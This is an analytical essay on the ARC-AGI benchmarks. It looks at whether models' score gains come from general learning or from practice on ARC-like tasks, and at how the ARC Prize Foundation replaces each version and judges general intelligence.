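Counting only grids solved with the intended rule narrows o3's apparent lead over people. With Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, but only 55% with the intended rule. The comparable human figure ranges from 54%, if none of the unclear rules were the intended ones, to about 67%, if they matched the intended ones as often as the rest did. People may therefore be about level with o3 or well ahead of it.

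The model may not have used its stated rule to find its answer, but the grid followed from the rule in over 90% of the cases the group checked. Judging rules also involves some discretion. Four annotators working independently agreed on about 85% of a sample.

However, shortcuts are weak evidence of preparation. The colour codes are visible when a grid is given as digits, so a solver with no prior exposure to ARC might use them too. Nobody has tested whether people would do the same if they had to work from digits. The study does show that a correct grid is weaker evidence of understanding than it appears.

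*PotARCin* checks understanding in a way that doesn't rely on judging explanations. Besides the usual answer, the model has to use each rule in five ways:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- decide which of five new examples follow it
- invent an example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

If the rule is "write the most common colour once for each time it occurs", working backwards from 3 3 3 3 means drawing any grid with four 3s and fewer of every other colour.

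On the public tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all five checks for 58% of the rules, GPT-5.4 for 47% and Opus 4.6 for 38%. On the new puzzles, no model passed all five for more than 8%. Passing all five checks is harder than passing any one of them, so these figures understate how well the models did on individual checks. If the checks were independent, GPT-5.4's pass rates on each would give a combined rate of only 34% on the public tasks, rather than 47%.

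The contradictions are more informative. The group examined cases where a model had written a correct program for a public task but failed another check on the same rule. Only 21% of those wrong answers agreed with the model's own program, so most errors didn't come from consistently applying a misunderstood rule. But each check began a new conversation, so a model may have inferred a different rule each time. Nobody gave people the five checks, so it is unknown how often people would contradict themselves.

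### Fewer moves than people

ARC-AGI-3 records every action, so it shows both whether a player wins a new game and how quickly the player learns it. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's average action count was 51.7% below the human figure. The 96% must come from runs with OpenAI's adapter or cover only the levels Astra finished, because a system that beat people on 96% of all levels would score far above Astra's 62.7% under the Standard harness.

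Chollet would count the actions taken in a game as experience, and Astra needed few of them. ARC Prize also reports that the model turned each game into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the game. This is good evidence that Astra learns efficiently within a game. But someone who had played hundreds of similar games would also waste few moves on the next one. The human testers were new to their games, and we can't tell from action counts how much of Astra's efficiency came from practice before the test.

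Models released only months earlier had failed almost completely. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by the two models, which had official scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was to find out what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture.

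Sometimes a model completed a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from the mistake.

Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. This mistake suggests that neither had practised much on games like ARC-AGI-3's, since a player familiar with those would be less likely to make it.

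Some of these failures may have happened because the models lost their private reasoning between moves. That could explain why a model won a level and then seemed to forget how, but it is less likely to explain why a model mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout.

According to Alberto's account of the Foundation's analysis, by July GPT-5.6 Sol usually understood how a game worked but lost later, when it had to plan. By September, Astra could both understand the games and plan. Models might improve in this order because they were getting better at learning, or because they had been trained on imitation games since the public ones appeared in March.

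### Gains on other tests

If Astra is a better learner in general, it should also have improved on tests unrelated to ARC. Infobae's *El récord de GPT-6 Astra en ARC-AGI-3 dependió de un ajuste clave* (2026) gives results for everyday computer tasks, and ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* gives them for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers software development and similar work. The last column shows how much of the distance to 100% Astra covered:

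| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday computer tasks | 65.7% | 72.6% | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 33% |
| ARC-AGI-3, minimal software | 7.8% | 62.7% | 60% |

Astra improved on all three tests, so its progress wasn't confined to ARC. The ARC gain was by far the largest, as one would expect if OpenAI had prepared the model for such games. But ARC-AGI-3 squares the efficiency ratio, so a moderate improvement in play can produce a disproportionately large rise in the score. Gains on the other two tests aren't pure measures of general ability either, since AI developers have strong commercial reasons to train for office work and programming.

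In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims about AI, called Astra impressive but argued that the key question is how robust its models of new situations are. He expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. Success on such tasks would be better evidence of general learning than another ARC score, because they rarely have a fixed set of rules that a developer can imitate.

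OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o3-preview on public ARC tasks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't appear to have made a similar disclosure about ARC-AGI-3, so outsiders don't know whether the companies trained their newest models on its 25 public games or on imitations of them.

### The missing experiment

Preparation probably doesn't explain the whole rise in scores. Opus 4.6 solved most of a set of newly written puzzles, and Astra improved on work unrelated to grids. Familiarity with ARC probably contributed too, since scores fell when testers changed the symbols or puzzles. But each of those drops has another possible cause, and none of the tests measures how much of the rise came from preparation.

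Measuring it would require training the same model twice. A laboratory could take a partly trained model that had seen no ARC material and continue its training in two copies. One copy would get ARC tasks and generated lookalikes, and the other an equal amount of unrelated material. Both would then attempt the same hidden tasks with the same software and computing budget. Preparation's share of the rise since an older model would be

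$$\text{share} = \frac{S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}}{S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{old}}}$$

where S is the score of each model. If the older model scored 10%, the copy with ARC practice 80% and the copy without it 55%, preparation would account for 25 of the 70 points gained, or 36%.

The two copies should also attempt puzzles in a domain unlike ARC. If the practised copy did better there too, practice would have improved its general reasoning as well as its coverage of ARC tasks. The result might not apply to other models, since a stronger one may need less practice or benefit more from it.

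Removing every trace of ARC from the training data would be difficult. Any ARC material left in the second copy's training data would probably raise that copy's score, so the experiment would understate the effect of preparation.

Only the developer of a leading commercial model can train a second copy of it without ARC-style puzzles, but outside researchers could do this with small models. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) already uses some of the necessary controls. It varies single features within families of generated tasks and reserves the original ARC tasks for a separate test. Adding a second copy of each model, trained without the puzzles, would give a first estimate of how much practice on them raises scores.

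## Replacing the benchmark with new versions

Outsiders can't undo a commercial model's practice on ARC-style tasks, but the ARC Prize Foundation can change the test. According to its testing policy, its two main defences against exposure of the hidden tasks are zero data retention and a new version of ARC roughly every year. The Foundation has replaced the benchmark twice and is working on a fourth version.

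### How long each version lasted

The grand prize in the Foundation's contests requires a score of 85%, which is a convenient threshold for considering a version nearly saturated. All scores in the table come from the semi-private tasks, except the 20% from the 2020 contest.

| Version | Release | Best score near release | First score above 85% | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 20% (2020 contest) | 87.5%, o3-preview, December 2024 | 61 |
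| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0%, o3 and o3-mini | 90.4%, Claude Opus 5, July 2026, or slightly earlier | At most 16 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | March 2026 | No test | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | 0.50%, Claude Opus 4.6 | None by December 2026; the best is 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 | More than 8 |

(The launch post from ARC Prize (2026) gives 0.26% for ARC-AGI-3. The 0.50% comes from the April rescoring.)

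ARC-AGI-1 was the target of a serious effort for only part of the 61 months. Its best scores were still around 34% in early 2024. ARC Prize's *Blog* dates the announcement of the million-dollar contest to 11 June 2024, and o3-preview's result came six months later. But that run cost $456,000, and ARC Prize's leaderboard now shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Under that limit, ARC-AGI-1 would have lasted longer.

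For ARC-AGI-2, 16 months is an upper limit, because GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 90% before Opus 5 did. The Foundation's results table also dates an 89.2% score by Claude Fable 5 to 9 June, but the table begins on that day, so it can't show whether another model reached that score earlier. Competitors working offline took 20 months to reach the 91.25% that the Foundation announced in December 2026.

Developers could see part of ARC-AGI-3 before its release. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Foundation published three of the games in July 2025 and held a 30-day preview contest. The winner, a small network from Tufa Labs that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Counted from that preview instead of the release, ARC-AGI-3 lasted about 13 months under the adapter condition rather than five.

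### ARC-AGI-2: harder tasks in the same format

The Foundation's founders began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, long before any model threatened the original. ARC Prize describes what was wrong with ARC-AGI-1 and what changed:

| Weakness of ARC-AGI-1 | Change in ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|
| Brute-force search could solve about half the private tasks | Tasks with several interacting rules; no evaluation tasks that 2020 entrants had solved |
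| One set of 100 private tasks supplied the feedback in every contest | Separate semi-private and private sets of 120 tasks each |
| The sets differed in difficulty | Average human accuracy within one percentage point across the sets |
| Only two people had officially tried the private tasks | Tests with 407 people |
| Able people solved over 97% of the tasks with little effort | Tasks that take deliberate thought |

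To make the sets comparable, the Foundation measured what share of testers fully solved each task, then distributed the tasks so that the sets' average solve rates matched. It also had reviewers look for pairs of tasks that a single program could probably solve, and kept only one task from each pair.

Brute-force search takes much more computation when a task combines rules. If a search program has 100 basic operations, it needs to try at most 10,000 combinations to find a two-step rule, but up to a trillion to find a six-step one. In one ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver has to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one landed, so the solver can't skip any steps.

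The program that won the 2020 contest fell from 17% on ARC-AGI-1 to 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, or about two tasks. o3 and the best contest entry of 2024 fell at least as steeply, so the new tasks were harder for all three, and the drop doesn't show that they resist brute force in particular. Smarter search still solves some ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, reports that a program with no neural network solves 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in about 30 seconds of processor time each.

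The Foundation kept the grid format so that researchers could reuse their tools. This also let competitors reuse their puzzle generators and trained models, so a laboratory's earlier practice on grid puzzles still prepared it for the new version.

### ARC-AGI-3: a different kind of task

By January 2026 the Foundation believed that commercial models had been trained on tasks like ARC's. Another set of grids would not have solved this problem, so ARC-AGI-3 used games instead. Unlike earlier versions, it also had more hidden material than public, with 110 hidden games and 25 public ones.

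The designers intended the hidden games to be out-of-distribution, meaning different from the public games in kind and not only in detail. The hidden games use a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap. Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the collection. The designers compared games within the collection using the program-length test, which replaced the reviewers' judgement with a number. They banned letters, digits and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and they named the games with four-character codes because a descriptive name might have revealed the goal.

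To qualify, a level must be one that random play solves no more than once in 10,000 tries, a rule meant to prevent brute-force solutions. Tutorial levels are exempt, and random play wins the first level of one public game once in 355 tries.

It is hard to tell whether the private games differ in kind from the public ones. Tufa Labs could study only the public games before its system scored 72.56% on the private ones. Either the two sets have more in common than the designers intended, or the system is good at learning new games.

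### What fresh tasks repair

New hidden tasks always fix the problems of leaked tasks and overfitting from repeated scoring, because nobody has a copy of the new tasks or any scores on them. They remove the advantage developers gain from practice only if they differ in kind from the tasks developers practised on.

The heavily drilled model from the earlier example shows the difference. It solves 95% of the tasks that resemble its practice and 35% of the others, and since its practice covers three quarters of the hidden tasks, it scores 80%. Suppose that a tenth of those tasks have also leaked and that it solves all of these. Its score is then

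$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.80 = 82\%$$

Fresh tasks of the same kind remove the leak and bring the score down to 80%. If the fresh tasks are so different that practice covers only a fifth of them, the score becomes

$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.35 = 47\%$$

These numbers are invented, and a larger leak would matter more. But a laboratory can train its models on millions of generated puzzles, while only 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks can leak, so I expect such training to be a larger problem than leaks for commercial models. If so, replacing the tasks every year with others of the same kind would fix only the smaller problem.

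The tasks in both of the Foundation's replacements were harder as well as new, so the fall in scores at each release can't show how much of the earlier score came from leakage or practice.

### Chollet's criterion for general intelligence

Chollet would have a reason to make new versions even if no task ever leaked. In December 2024 he wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Chollet and colleagues treat the whole series as a search for such tasks. When developers build systems that can do one, the designers look for another.

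Under this criterion, a single task that ordinary people find easy and AI can't do is enough to show that general intelligence hasn't arrived. Even an AI that solved every existing task might fail a new one that people find easy, so a fixed benchmark could never show that general intelligence has arrived, even if its tasks were kept secret.

The Foundation may not be able to keep replacing the benchmark, because its designers could run out of ideas for new tasks while AI still has weaknesses. The tasks also have to fit on a screen and have a result that a program can check, so new versions could stop exposing weaknesses even if AI still has many that such tasks can't test.

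The word "easy" also leaves room for interpretation. An ARC-AGI-2 task takes people about ten times as long as an ARC-AGI-1 task, and a successful attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game takes a median of eight minutes. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten testers completed each one. If only one person in five could complete a game, it would still have a 62% chance of passing that test:

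$$1 - 0.8^{10} - 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{9} = 0.62$$

Many of the games far exceeded that, with six or more successful testers. Still, the Foundation could keep finding "gaps" for years by gradually accepting tasks that fewer people can do. To apply Chollet's criterion strictly, it would need to set in advance what share of people must succeed.

### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that the Foundation had begun ARC-AGI-4 by March 2026 and planned a fifth version. The Foundation intended to release one version a year for the next two years if AI progress warranted it.

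The Foundation's pages describe plans for ARC-AGI-4 only in general terms. In September, when GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 with its adapter, ARC Prize pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. It said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Faisal adds that ARC-AGI-4 is planned for the first quarter of 2027 and names the weakness it should expose the "invention gap". The new tasks should require new ideas, whereas earlier versions could be solved with known ones.

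I have seen no sample task or scoring rule, and invention seems difficult to fit into the ARC series. A program can check whether a grid is correct or a game has been won, but a new idea has no answer key. If the Foundation finds a way to check inventions with a program, developers can use the same check to generate practice material. If it relies on human judges, scores will be slower to produce and easier to dispute.

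It is also unclear whether ordinary people find invention easy. Chollet's criterion requires tasks that people can do without training, and few people have ever improved an AI system. ARC-AGI-4 will have to test small inventions that most people can manage, perhaps devising a tool or a game. Otherwise it will measure something other than the gap he described.

### Did the goalposts move?

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in its scores would be real progress towards general intelligence. Six months later a model scored 99.9%, and the Foundation announced that general intelligence hadn't arrived and that it was considering the next test. To a critic, the Foundation seems to raise the standard for general intelligence whenever a model gets close to meeting it.

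The Foundation has a fairly good defence. It says it warned at the launch that a perfect score would prove nothing of the kind, and Chollet had published his criterion more than a year before. It also called Astra's result a major milestone, which agrees with what Chollet told Semafor's source. The next target was also on record before ARC-AGI-3 came out. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation were still science fiction.

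The Foundation has also admitted that it was wrong to predict that AI would need many more actions than people even in the games it solved. Astra needed fewer. If the Foundation had only wanted to keep AI from passing, it could have changed the measure without admitting the mistake.

But I think the objection is right about the criterion itself. No test result can satisfy it, and nobody has specified how long designers must fail to find a new task, or how many designers must try, before the search counts as over. For now, the Foundation decides when that is. It could make the claim testable by publishing every kind of task it tries, including those that AI solves immediately. If AI immediately solved a growing share of them, that would show the gap closing.

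### Comparing scores across versions

A score of 50% means something different on each version. On the grids, it is the share of test inputs or tasks the system solved, while on the games it also depends on the number of moves. Scores from 2019 to 2026 therefore don't form a single measure of progress.

Examiners in education usually repeat some old questions in each new exam so they can tell whether lower scores come from a harder exam or weaker students. New versions of ARC can't reuse old tasks without giving up novelty, because those tasks may have leaked.

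Instead, the Foundation tests the same models on several versions. These are some of the results that ARC Prize lists for October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
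| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (NVIDIA) | 22.7% | 1.9% | Not listed |

The old versions are still useful for comparing weaker models. Nemotron and Muse Spark Open score 66 points apart on ARC-AGI-1. But ARC-AGI-1 barely separates the strongest models, and Inkling scores only two points below Fable 5.2. The gap between those two is 95 points on ARC-AGI-3, although some of it may come from the harness, which the table doesn't specify.

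If enough models were tested on both versions, a statistician could convert scores on one version into rough equivalents on the next. This would assume that developers had prepared every model equally for both. If they had spent years preparing a model for grid puzzles but not for games, it would appear to have become less able.

### Choosing tasks that models fail

Selection can make later progress look faster than it is. Suppose a designer has many candidate tasks, and a model's chance p of solving them is spread evenly from 0 to 1. She keeps only those that it fails in each of k attempts. When the same model tries the kept tasks again, its expected score is

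$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^k\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp} = \frac{1}{k+2}$$

If the designer selected tasks that a model had failed once, the model would go from 0% to 33% on a retest without any improvement. If it had failed each task eight times, it would still reach 10%. Other models would benefit too, because the designer chose tasks that target one model's weaknesses, and the other models' weaknesses are somewhat different.

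ARC-AGI-3 shows little sign of this. Its published selection rules concern human testers and random play, and scores didn't rebound with new models after the release. In May, ARC Prize still reported scores below 0.5% for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

The choice of format matters more. The Foundation picked games because models were bad at exploring without instructions, and it checked its design with early AI tests. It divides the ability to play the games into exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. Suppose a model needs all four to complete a game, and succeeds 95% of the time at three of them but only 5% of the time at exploration. If these chances are independent, it completes 4% of the games. Raising exploration alone to 95% increases that to 81%. The gain is real, but only the model's exploration has improved.

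The Foundation would answer that finding such weaknesses is the purpose of ARC. ARC Prize (2025) credits the first version with pinpointing the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. I find this convincing, because a sudden rise in scores is good evidence that a particular ability has appeared. But it is poor evidence of how fast AI is improving overall, and a headline that compares 0.5% in March with 99.9% in September encourages readers to infer that overall pace from the rise.

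### New targets with shorter lives

Once a new version is out, developers can prepare for it as they did for the last one. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar games. (The article contrasts it with earlier models, but the 2025 preview had already shown the format to everyone.)

Results on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games maintained by Guanghan Ning, give some support to this suspicion. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on the genre, though Witness is one person's benchmark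 and results from single games are noisy.

Competition on the benchmarks has also grown. The 2020 contest offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The two contests of 2026 offered $2 million and drew 8,466 teams, though some may be counted twice. They received 98,208 entries, more than six times the number in 2025. This attention, better models or both could explain why later versions lasted less time, but three versions are too few to establish a trend.

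Each version costs more to run than the last. Testing Gemini 3 Pro on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks cost about $97, at $0.81 per task. The Foundation's twelve published runs of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, one for each harness and level of reasoning, cost about $358,500 in total. Testing people is much cheaper. The Foundation recorded 2,893 human attempts at 414 candidate games, from which it built a benchmark of 135. I estimate that the testers received between $37,000 and $60,000 in total, based on about nine attempts per session and the stated rates of pay.

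A benchmark can be useful even if it doesn't last long. Between March and September 2026, the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 without a provider's adapter rose from 0.50% to 62.7%, passing 7.8% and 30.2% in July. During the same period, the leading models were already hard to tell apart on the grids. Alberto predicted in July that the games would be used up by the end of the year, and he was right about the scores with an adapter.

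If each version takes a year to build and is solved five months after release, there will be no unsolved version more than half the time. If ARC-AGI-4 appears in the first quarter of 2027 as planned, it will arrive four to seven months after Astra scored 99.9%. Until then, the Standard condition is the only part of ARC where the best commercial models still have much room to improve.
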